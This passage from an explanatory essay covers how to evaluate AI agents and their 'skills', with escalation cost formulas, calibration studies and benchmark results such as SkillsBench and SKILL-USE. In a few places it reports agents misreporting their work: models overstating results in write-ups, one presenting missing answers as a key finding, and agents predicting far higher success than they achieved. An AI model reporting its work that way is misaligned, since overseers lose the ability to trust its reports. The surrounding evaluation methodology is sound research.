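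Citations measure attention, so they leave out the scientist's skill at noticing when a result is too clean. Scientific Judge had no access to the data behind an abstract, so it could not detect such a result. It might even rank one higher, since a striking false claim can collect many citations before anyone refutes it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first, and that taste may also include judging whether an experiment is feasible. Nobody tested whether the proposed ideas worked.

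Citations also average the views of a whole field, whereas a company usually wants the judgment of one team or one person. *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) try to learn an individual researcher's taste. Getting enough data for this is difficult. Scientific Judge's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of pairs doubled, and few experts have left records of even a thousand comparable decisions.

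A company could collect ratings instead, but ratings are noisy. When professionals compared pieces of work for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, they agreed on which was better only about 70% of the time, according to Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast. If each grader independently matches some common verdict with probability $q$, then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.70$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.82. So even a model that had learned the common verdict perfectly would agree with any one grader only about 82% of the time.

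### When to call a person

The scientist could look at every result herself, but then the agent would save her little. Suppose following up a false result costs the laboratory $2,000, half an hour of her time costs $50, and the agent is wrong about 4% of results of this kind.

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent is wrong, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, $L$ the cost of an error and $R$ the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, it is $p(1-c)L + R$, because some errors get through and the laboratory has to pay for the review. The agent should therefore escalate when

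$$p \times c \times L > R$$

A reviewer who catches every error saves 0.04 × 1 × $2,000 = $80 on average and is worth calling. One who catches 60% of errors saves $48, slightly less than the $50 the review costs. At these prices, a reviewer has to catch more than 62.5% of errors to save more than the review costs.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's rejection rule, under which a program declines to classify a case when it is too uncertain. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) expresses the rule as a threshold, assuming a perfect reviewer. The agent acts alone only if its chance of being right is at least $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the cost of an error divided by the cost of a review. Here $k$ is 40, so the threshold is 97.5%.

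Reviewers can also spoil correct work. If the scientist catches every error but wrongly rejects 2% of sound results, and each wrong rejection costs as much as an error, the saving falls from $80 to

$$(0.04 - 0.96 \times 0.02) \times \$2{,}000 = \$41.60$$

and she is no longer worth calling. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found this effect in a simulation with an environmental AI system. The system was right 92.7% of the time by itself. When it sent 44% of its cases to a reviewer who was 90% accurate, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With a 95% accurate reviewer, it rose to 93.6%.

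When experts have limited capacity, the burden of sending them another case also depends on how many are already waiting, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. An agent that escalates freely in the morning may leave the scientist no time to review the worst result of the afternoon.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that handing over a decision is most useful before the agent commits to an action, because later steps may be impossible to undo. The laboratory's agent should therefore raise its doubts before it orders materials for the next experiment. The same study distinguishes escalation, in which the agent hands over the decision, from clarification, in which it asks a question and keeps control of the task. If the agent asks whether each point is an average of several measurements, which would make the curve smoother, the scientist spends a minute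 answering instead of half an hour.

A supervisor can't tell whether the arrangement works from the agent's escalation rate alone. *READY or Not* (2026) makes this point about business agents and evaluates the agent and its reviewers as one system. The newsletter Confluence (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had 20 minutes to review five documents with known errors. The laboratory could borrow this design to estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches. With the scientist's agreement, it could slip a few flawed results into her queue and count how many she sends back.

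Some errors are so serious that an agent should refer every ambiguous case to an expert, however much of the expert's time that takes. The skill for glucose results, for example, sends every ambiguous reading to a biochemist because a patient could die.

### The agent's own estimate of its errors

The chance of error, $p$, is the hardest input to obtain, and an agent's own estimate of it can be far too low. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

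Even a small error in the estimate can make the rule fail. If the agent thinks it is wrong 1% of the time but the true figure is 4%, it values a perfect review at $20 instead of $80 and doesn't ask for one. *Act or Escalate?* proves that, in its model, expected cost rises as the agent's estimates get further from the true values in either direction.

Newer models still have this problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had recent models try to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had developed. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups.

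Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates of success by telling the agent to look for bugs. Estimates made before the agent started also tended to separate successes from failures better than a review afterwards did, though the difference was not always significant.

The agent's past results are a safer basis for estimating its chance of error. If it claimed to be 99% sure of 300 results and 12 were wrong, the laboratory should assume a 4% chance of error the next time it claims to be 99% sure. This estimate requires correct answers for results that nobody escalated. An agent that learns only from reviewed cases, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, gets no feedback on the mistakes it was confident enough to keep, so the scientist should also check a random sample of the unescalated results. The laboratory should repeat the count for each new model.

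### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how well six models did work that Epoch's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks, so the index was a poor guide to how well they would do this work.

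Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let a model decide whether its own work needs review.

In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. They did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

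One of GPT-6 Astra's failures resembles the problem of the too-clean result. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup after seeing that many blanks. A check that counts blank answers is now easy to write, but the next faulty experiment will probably go wrong in some other way.

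Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The test was also small and run by one employer. The models were given a new employee's briefing, so the test didn't measure how much a skill written by Epoch's experienced staff would have helped.

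### The case for waiting for better models

Perhaps none of this effort is necessary, because better models will acquire such judgment without anyone writing it down. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the experiment on scientific taste, where training a specialized judge brought very little gain over a general model. GPT-5.4, which had no special training on citation pairs, scored 81.6% on the main test, about one point below Scientific Judge, and outscored it on computer science papers by 87.5% to 83.5%.

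Agents are also getting better at whole jobs. Epoch's top score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's rate has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%.

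Models may also be starting to learn from practice, as experts do. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* described how models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since become the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

Players of a board game soon find out how they did, but a scientist's sense of what real data looks like can take years to form, partly through results that turn out to be wrong long after she first sees them. A model could learn this from the same history if it were recorded, but most laboratories keep poor records of abandoned results, and journals publish few of them. Waiting for models to learn a judgment therefore makes most sense when public writing reflects it or quick feedback can teach it,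 and least sense for one organisation's unwritten standards.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. If he is right, written rules will do less to fix them, and worked cases and human reviewers will matter more while those weaknesses remain.

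The laboratory doesn't have to predict how long that will be, because it can test each new model, without any examples, on the pairs it kept out of the skill and compare the verdicts with the scientist's. If they match, the laboratory can remove the examples from the skill. The escalation rule adjusts in the same way. At an error rate of 1%, even a perfect reviewer saves only $20, so the agent should stop paying $50 for her time.

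## Testing whether a skill improves the agent's work

A skill can describe an expert's method accurately and include good checks without improving the agent's work. The agent may have already known the method, or the extra instructions may interfere with its work. The way to find out is to run the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill and compare the results.

### The paired comparison

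A *paired evaluation* runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill, keeping the model, harness, files and tests the same. Tasks vary so much in difficulty that if the agent had the skill on one group of tasks and not on another, a difference in results might only reflect which group was easier.

Suppose the agent attempts each of $n$ tasks several times. If it passes task $i$ in a share $w_i$ of its attempts with the skill and $o_i$ without it, the average gain is

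$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i - o_i)$$

This is the difference between the two pass rates. *Normalised gain*, a measure from research on physics teaching, divides that difference by the room left for improvement:

$$g = \frac{\text{with} - \text{without}}{1 - \text{without}}$$

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, reported both figures for every combination of model and harness they tested. In the February version of the paper, one combination passed 22.0% of the time without skills and 45.3% with them. The gain was 23.3 percentage points, and the normalised gain was

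$$\frac{0.453 - 0.220}{1 - 0.220} \approx 0.299$$

The skills closed about 30% of the gap to a perfect score. This is a net figure, so they may have fixed more than 30% of the failures while breaking some tasks that the agent used to pass.

Percentage-point gain and normalised gain can rank results differently. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points from a starting rate of 51.5%, and the weaker MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points from 18.1%. GPT-5.5 nevertheless had the higher normalised gain, at 32.6% compared with 20.5%. Normalised gain is also a poor measure of harm, because an agent that falls from 90% to 80% gets the same score, −100%, as one that falls from 50% to zero.

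### What SkillsBench found

Volunteers contributed the SkillsBench tasks, which come from fields such as finance, geology and software. Each task has real data, instructions written by a person, a program that tests the result, and one or more skills. The instructions don't mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them itself.

The benchmark tests the agent without skills, with the *curated* skills that came with the task, and with *self-generated* skills that an agent wrote beforehand. The table compares the February results with those in the later version.

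| | February 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Average gain from curated skills | +16.2 points | +16.6 points |
| Change from self-generated skills | −1.3 points (5 combinations) | −8.1 to −11.5 points (3 combinations) |
| Tasks on which curated skills lowered the pass rate | 16 | 13 |

The February paper gives inconsistent totals: 84 or 86 tasks, 7,308 or 7,294 runs, and an average gain of 16.2 or 12.66 points. Both the models and the tasks changed between the two versions, so the near-identical gains don't show that skills help newer models as much as older ones. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares the 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and finds only 79 in both, some with new instructions, skills or files.

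One skill raised agents' pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5% on a task that required using river-flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents set simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. The skill named the distribution that US government hydrologists use, Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the commands for fitting it. Any hydrologist could have written this down. The distribution was probably in the models' training data, but the agents didn't use it without the skill.

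The gains varied widely by field.

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With curated skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
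| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most in fields where models have seen few written procedures in training. The low rankings of software and mathematics fit this explanation, but each field has just five to 16 tasks, so one or two unusual tasks can move a field several places.

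The number and length of the skills seemed to matter as well.

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Without skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 32.2% | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 43 | 34.4% | 19.0 |
| Four or more | 21 | 34.8% | 10.1 |
| Compact text | 22 | 37.6% | 19.0 |
| Standard length | 22 | 19.8% | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3% | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 39.3% | 0.7 |

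These figures compare different tasks, because nobody reran the same task with a shortened version of a long skill. The tasks with standard-length skills also had the most room for improvement. By normalised gain, compact skills did better, at about 30% against 27%. The poor result for comprehensive skills comes from only five tasks, and the experiment may have disadvantaged these skills. Li and colleagues report that the harness dropped the oldest text once the context exceeded 8,000 tokens, and long instructions would reach that limit soonest.

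The results for self-generated skills are also hard to interpret. In two of the three combinations, one agent wrote the skills in advance and a fresh agent did the task. The researchers read 12 traces from these runs, and ten contain no sign that the second agent opened the new skills. In other runs the skill was wrong. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent followed it and reported a mass about a thousand times off. Li and colleagues later changed that task's test to accept the millimetre reading, so the error was at least partly due to the task.

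### Reruns on newer models

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran all 87 tasks in the autumn with GPT-5.5 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, each in three harnesses. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 4.6 to 19.5 points in all nine combinations of model and harness.

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness is the one combination tested in both studies, so it gives a rough idea of how well the results replicate. Li and colleagues measured a gain of 19.7 points. Cheng and colleagues measured 11.9 in their rerun, even though they explicitly told the agents to use the skills. Both gains are substantial, but a team that had planned around the larger one would have expected too much.

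On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. Some of these reversals are probably luck, since each agent had only three attempts per condition. Even if the skills had no effect, an agent with an even chance of passing a task would score differently on two sets of three attempts about 69% of the time.

At least one reversal looks real. In an exam-scheduling task, the skills recommended *integer programming*, an exact but demanding method. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three times without the skills, once with a simpler search that gradually improves a rough timetable. With the skills, it ran out of time on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same skills. When its solver failed during one attempt, it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed. The exam task is also among those where skills hurt most in Li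 and colleagues' results. A sentence telling the agent when to give up on the exact method might have prevented the failures.

GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in both studies, but newer models are stronger, so neither study shows how much skills help today's best models.

### The case against the headline figure

*SkillsBench Review*, a Substack essay about the February version of the benchmark, is the most detailed published critique. It praises the paired design and the vetting of tasks, and objects mainly to how the tasks and skills were chosen.

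The reviewers' central objection is that the same people wrote the tasks and the skills. Li and colleagues say that contributors wrote skills independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or earlier experience. But the reviewers found that each skill file they examined had been submitted by the corresponding task's author. In one task, the agent had to compare hedge funds' holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and the skill included a script for comparing exactly those quarters. The skill didn't contain the answer, but it fitted the task far better than a skill from a public registry would. The pass rate on this task rose from zero to 68.5% in the later results, one of the largest gains in the benchmark.

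The reviewers also point out that the most striking results had little evidence behind them. The February paper reported gains of 51.9 points in healthcare, based on two tasks, and 41.9 points in manufacturing, based on three. One healthcare task was to convert laboratory results to common units, as the hospital group's skill does. The later version has no separate healthcare category.

The benchmark had no law tasks. Contributors earned co-authorship of the paper, which is worth more to a graduate student than to a lawyer. The benchmark also accepts only tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which excludes tasks such as judging whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. It therefore shows little about skills that encode expert judgment, which are the hardest to write and perhaps the most valuable.

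The selection rules probably inflate the average gain too. Before accepting a task, reviewers ran it with and without its skills, and they rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference. The skills were also better than usual, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on Li and colleagues' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing whether shared authorship matters. For the 23 tasks that came with one skill, they searched almost 38,000 public skills and had a model choose the five most relevant. The agents then attempted each task with each skill.

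| Combination | No skill | Benchmark's own skill | Public skills (average of five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 16.5% |

Averaged over the three combinations, the benchmark's own skills added about 10 points and the public ones about 4. So skills written without the task in mind helped less than half as much. Authorship may not be the whole reason, since the public skills may also have been worse. On the laboratory task, the public skill that the model ranked first could convert a value only if the agent already knew its unit, and working out the unit was the hard part.

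### Little effect in software

Three studies of programming found much smaller effects. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 98 public skills instead of from tasks. They matched each skill with a real software project and had a model write ten tasks that called for what the skill taught. Four agents, each a different combination of model and harness, then did every task once with the skill and once without it. The harness loaded the whole skill at the start, so the agent didn't have to find it.

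The agents passed an average of 76.6% of the tests on each task without the skills and 76.9% with them. The result was identical in 69% of the 3,920 pairs. Han and colleagues tested each skill statistically and found that four helped, two did harm and 92 had no detectable effect. Testing 98 useless skills at the usual 5% threshold would produce up to about five false findings, so some of those six effects may be due to chance.

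The largest effects are more convincing, because they appeared with every agent and Han and colleagues could often explain them. The most useful skill concerned Viper, a standard library for reading a program's settings. Without the skill, agents used Viper in half of their 40 attempts, and in the rest they tended to write their own, less reliable code. With the skill, they used Viper every time and passed 77% of the tests instead of 60%.

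Other skills led agents to disregard the task's instructions. In one task, the agent had to put four files in a folder called `ci/`, but the skill's template for this kind of file named a different folder, and the agent followed the template. It passed all 16 tests without the skill and only two with it. Misplaced or missing files accounted for a third of the worst losses.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied AGENTS.md files, which are similar to skills. They contain instructions that an agent reads at the start of every session on a software project, whatever the task. More than 60,000 public projects have one. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had committed such files, and tested four agents with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file.

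The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.21$). The model-written files lowered it by 2%, which could also be due to chance. Both kinds of file made agents take more steps, and the model-written ones raised costs by more than 20%.

The agents followed the instructions in the files, so ignored advice doesn't explain the weak results. Gloaguen and colleagues think that descriptions of the project's layout are useless, and that the files should contain only unusual requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere. But their experiment could hardly have detected the benefit of such requirements, because they told the model that wrote most of the new tests to accept any code that solved the problem. An agent therefore earned little credit for following the project's conventions.

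Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, asked whether a skill's content or merely its length affects the agent. Their benchmark, WebDev-Skills-Bench, has 50 web development projects of 20 tasks each. They matched the projects with 31 public skills, which gave 117 suitable pairs, and tested four models. Besides running each project with and without the skill, they ran it with an irrelevant skill of the same length, to within 5%. This allowed them to split the total effect in two:

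$$\text{relevant} - \text{none} = (\text{irrelevant} - \text{none}) + (\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant})$$

The first bracket is the effect of length, and the second is the effect of content. The table shows changes in the share of tasks each model passed within two attempts.

| Model | Total (points) | Length (points) | Content (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
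| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

Comparison with an irrelevant skill suggests that the four models did worse for two different reasons. Sonnet and Qwen apparently did worse because the text was long, so a shorter skill might help them. DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 seem to have done worse because of the advice itself. These conclusions are tentative because Sonnet's average score varied by about four points between repeated runs of the same condition. The effect on token use is much clearer, with the skills raising it by 72% to 394%.

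In one of the losses, the test penalised reasonable advice. A web page had a heading and a button that both read "Create Blog", and the test failed because it found the phrase twice. Without a skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" and passed. With a skill that said to name buttons after what they do, Sonnet chose "Create Blog Post", which still contained the phrase, so the test failed again. This second failure ended the project at the fourth of 20 tasks, although many users would probably prefer that label to "Submit".

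### Why the results differ

Agents in the software studies probably already knew most of what the skills contained, since there is so much public writing about programming. Software was near the bottom in SkillsBench too. The Viper skill helped because agents often failed to do what it recommended. A skill that taught one group of agents to install a test tool did not help the other groups, which were already installing it.

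Easy tasks only partly explain why some skills had no detectable effect. In about a third of Han and colleagues' pairs, the agent passed every test both with and without the skill, so the skill had nothing to improve. But 35 of the skills with no detectable effect covered tasks on which agents passed fewer than 80% of the tests, and 20 of those 35 changed the result by less than two points.

Han and colleagues' tasks may have hidden some of the skills' value. A model read the skill and then wrote tasks with detailed conditions for success, so an agent without the skill may have learned part of its content from those conditions. SkillsBench is biased in favor of skills, because contributors wrote or chose skills to suit their own tasks and reviewers discarded tasks on which the skills made no difference.

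The studies also score results differently, so the same improvement can look large in one and negligible in another. If a skill supplies one missing detail and the agent goes from passing 19 of 20 tests to passing all 20, Han and colleagues count a gain of 5 points. SkillsBench counts a gain of 100, because a failed attempt has become a pass.

Except for Cheng and colleagues' comparison of authors, nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance remains uncertain. But the studies agree that a skill helps most when it contains something the agent needs and would not otherwise know or do, such as the right distribution for floods or one firm's rule about payment dates. Good general advice about a popular subject will probably add little.

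### Testing one skill

A company that wants to know whether a particular skill will help with its own work should test it with the model and harness it plans to run, because results transfer poorly. With the same model, 40 of Han and colleagues' 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. Yang and Fan found almost no correlation between a skill's effect on one model and its effect on another. Measurement error accounts for some of this, but a company still can't assume that a skill tested elsewhere will work for its own agent.

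To test its skill for screening home insurance claims, the insurer should set aside a random sample of closed claims before it interviews anyone, and keep them from the interviewer and the claims handlers. Otherwise, the test might include the claim with the burst pipe and the brown rings on the ceiling, which the agent would get right because the skill describes it.

Someone who hasn't read the skill should choose the test claims and record the correct decisions. *SkillsBench Review* proposes that the skill's author see only a general description of the work or some example tasks. A surveyor's report may show whether a leak was sudden. If the insurer paid without a survey, two experienced handlers who took no part in the interviews could judge the claim separately.

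Next, the insurer should run the agent without the skill on some spare claims to check that there is room for improvement. If the agent decides 95% of them correctly, the skill can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points. That might still be worthwhile if the remaining mistakes are expensive.

The insurer may then want to test only the kinds of claim that the agent finds difficult. This is reasonable, but the insurer has to rerun the agent without the skill on the claims it selects. Suppose the agent has an even chance of getting each of 100 claims right. It fails about 50, and the insurer tests the skill on those. Even a useless skill will appear to raise the pass rate from zero to about 50%, because the agent failed those claims by chance the first time.

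Comparing the agent with and without the skill doesn't show whether writing the skill was worth the effort, because the insurer could have given the agent a search tool and the interview transcripts instead. In Kassis's experiment with mimeo, a keyword search over an expert's writings did nearly as well as the finished skill. The four conditions in the table separate the possible explanations.

| What the agent receives | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
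|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | – | – |
| The claim and the skill | The claim alone | The skill's total effect |
| The claim and a search tool for the transcripts and company guidelines | The claim and the skill | Whether turning this material into a skill added anything |
| The claim and an unrelated skill of the same length | The claim alone | The effect of the extra text |

To save money, the insurer can begin by testing the agent with the claim alone and with the claim plus the skill. If the skill helps, it is worth testing the search tool next, and if the skill does harm, it is worth testing the unrelated text. In every run that includes the skill, the harness should load it automatically. These runs therefore don't test whether the agent would open the skill unprompted. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes to study that by comparing hand-picked skills with those that agents choose themselves.

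### How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks depends on the size of the gain that the team wants to detect and on how much the skill's effect varies from task to task. For a paired comparison, the usual approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain to be detected and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences $w_i - o_i$. There is no factor of 2, unlike in the formula for two separate groups, because each task is its own comparison. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the two $z$ values add up to 2.8. If the spread is 30 points and the team wants to detect a gain of 5 points, it needs

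$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 30}{5}\right)^2 \approx 282$$

or about 280 tasks. Larger gains need far fewer.

| Gain to detect | Tasks needed if the spread is 30 points | Tasks needed if the spread is 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 280 | about 780 |
| 10 points | about 70 | about 200 |
| 20 points | about 18 | about 50 |

A spread of 50 points is realistic if the agent attempts each task only once per condition, because every difference is then −100, 0 or +100. For example, a skill that fixes 15% of the tasks and breaks 10% has an average gain of 5 points and a spread of about 50. Repeating each task several times reduces the spread by averaging out chance variation between attempts. Repetition can't replace a larger set of tasks, because the skill may really help with some tasks and hurt with others.

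The same formula gives the smallest gain each published study could reliably detect. With a spread of 30 points, that is about 9 points for SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks, for one combination of model and harness, and about 27 points for Han and colleagues, who used ten tasks per skill. Their "no detectable effect" is therefore weak evidence about any single skill, though their average over all 98 skills is much more reliable. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks, with one attempt per condition. Even if these counted as 552 separate tasks, with a spread of 50 points the study could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more, so it could not have confirmed a gain of 2.4 points.

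### Reading the result

Suppose the insurer tests 280 claims several times each, and the agent gets 62% right without the skill and 69% with it. The gain is 7 points, and the normalised gain is 7 divided by 38, or about 18%. If the spread is 30 points, the 95% confidence interval is

$$7 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{280}} \approx 7 \pm 3.5$$

so the true gain is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points. The skill helps, but the insurer still has to compare the benefit with the extra tokens and the handlers' time.

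The insurer should also read the traces for claims where the agent's work got worse. If the agent now sends a surveyor to every house with a stained ceiling, the skill may need another exception. After changing the skill, the insurer should test it on claims that nobody has used yet, because the author has now seen where the old version failed.

Some work, such as a letter explaining a refusal to a customer, has no single right answer. For such work, *SkillsBench Review* suggests having an expert compare two versions without knowing which one the agent wrote with the skill. If the skill makes no difference, experts should prefer its version about half the time. Detecting a true preference of 60% takes about 190 comparisons at the same levels of risk. The insurer should first remove obvious signs of the skill, such as a distinctive heading, or the experts may guess which version is which.

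Many teams have far fewer than 280 suitable cases. With 20 cases and a spread of 30 points, a team can reliably detect only gains of about 19 points or more. It can still check whether the skill corrects the mistakes it was written to fix and whether it causes new ones. That may be enough to justify a short skill that records a house rule, since the agent could not otherwise have known the rule. A long skill full of general advice needs more evidence, because any benefit would probably be too small to detect with 20 cases.

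## Running a library so that agents find and follow the right skill

In the insurer's trial, the harness loads the claims skill in every run, but in daily work an agent usually has to choose a skill from a library. Even a good skill is useless if the agent never opens it. The hospital group's skill for laboratory units illustrates four ways this can go wrong.

| Failure | Example | What the trace shows | Likely remedy |
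|---|---|---|---|
| The right skill is missing | A hospital sends urine results, which no skill covers | The agent opens nothing, or opens a skill for other work | Write a skill, or send the work to a person |
| The agent doesn't find it | Blood results arrive, and the agent converts them from memory | The agent never opens the right SKILL.md | Improve the description, or name the skill in the request |
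| The agent opens it and ignores it | The agent reads the instructions, then does the arithmetic itself | The agent opens SKILL.md but never runs the conversion script | Clarify the instructions and check the step |
| The agent applies it where it doesn't belong | The agent "corrects" a genuine glucose of 5.4 mg/dL in spinal fluid | The agent opens and follows the skill on work that its description excludes | State the exclusions more clearly, and have the script reject such input |

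An agent's trace can look the same whether the library lacks a suitable skill or the agent overlooked one, so someone has to check the library.

### Finding, following and holding back

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored these abilities separately. It tested eight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on 177 tasks written for 79 published skills. The agent had to decide for itself whether to open a skill. The study counted only requirements that a strong model would not have met without reading the skill.

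The *trigger* score $T$ is 1 if the agent opens the skill and 0 if it doesn't. *Compliance*, $C$, is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carries out, and *boundary*, $B$, is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respects. The combined score is

$$SU = T\,(0.7\,C + 0.3\,B)$$

so an agent that never opens the skill scores zero. The best average was 0.613, for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code. The table shows where three of the models fell short.

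| Model and harness | Opened the skill | Required steps done, once open | Prohibitions respected, once open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 94.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Codex | 88.1% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 32.4% | 58.8% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex | 65.0% | 57.1% | 70.1% |

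In Claude Code, DeepSeek followed skills almost as well as GPT-5.5 but opened them a third as often. A better skill description might help DeepSeek a lot, but it would do almost nothing for GPT-5.5, which needs help with the steps. When the whole skill was in the context window from the start, agents used it more often but followed it no more closely.

Agents also have to leave a skill alone when it doesn't apply. Han, Xu and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but didn't need its procedure. The six models they tested agreed on 44 of these. On the other nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the times a model opened a skill needlessly, although they were among the best at using skills that did apply.

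Following half of a skill may be worse than having none. The researchers matched 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. Agents with a combined score below about 0.5 completed less of the task than they did without the skill, and those above it completed more. One explanation is that an agent starts using the skill's tools or file format and then doesn't finish the procedure. But a run that failed for an unrelated reason would also leave steps undone, so the comparison doesn't prove that half-following caused the lower completion.

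### Leaving the agent alone, reminding it and telling it

*MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much prompting an agent needs. Nine models in the same two harnesses attempted 154 medical and biological tasks, including clinical calculations and screening papers for a review.

| What the agent received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No skill | 19.4% |
| The skill, with no reminder | 38.4% |
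| The skill and a general reminder to use relevant skills | 46.7% |
| The skill and an instruction to read it and apply its steps | 82.3% |

The explicit instruction more than doubled accuracy, even though it did not reveal any medical knowledge or the answer. This overstates the usual benefit because the researchers drew most of the tasks from public benchmarks, keeping those that an agent failed when left alone but passed when told to use the skill. They acknowledge that the problem may not be widespread in medical work.

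Most of the loss in Claude Code came from unopened skills. Without the explicit instruction, agents opened the skill in 12% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, and their accuracy was 26% and 50%. With it, the two harnesses scored within two points of each other. The opening rate in Claude Code is far below that in Skill-Use, probably in part because of how the researchers chose the tasks.

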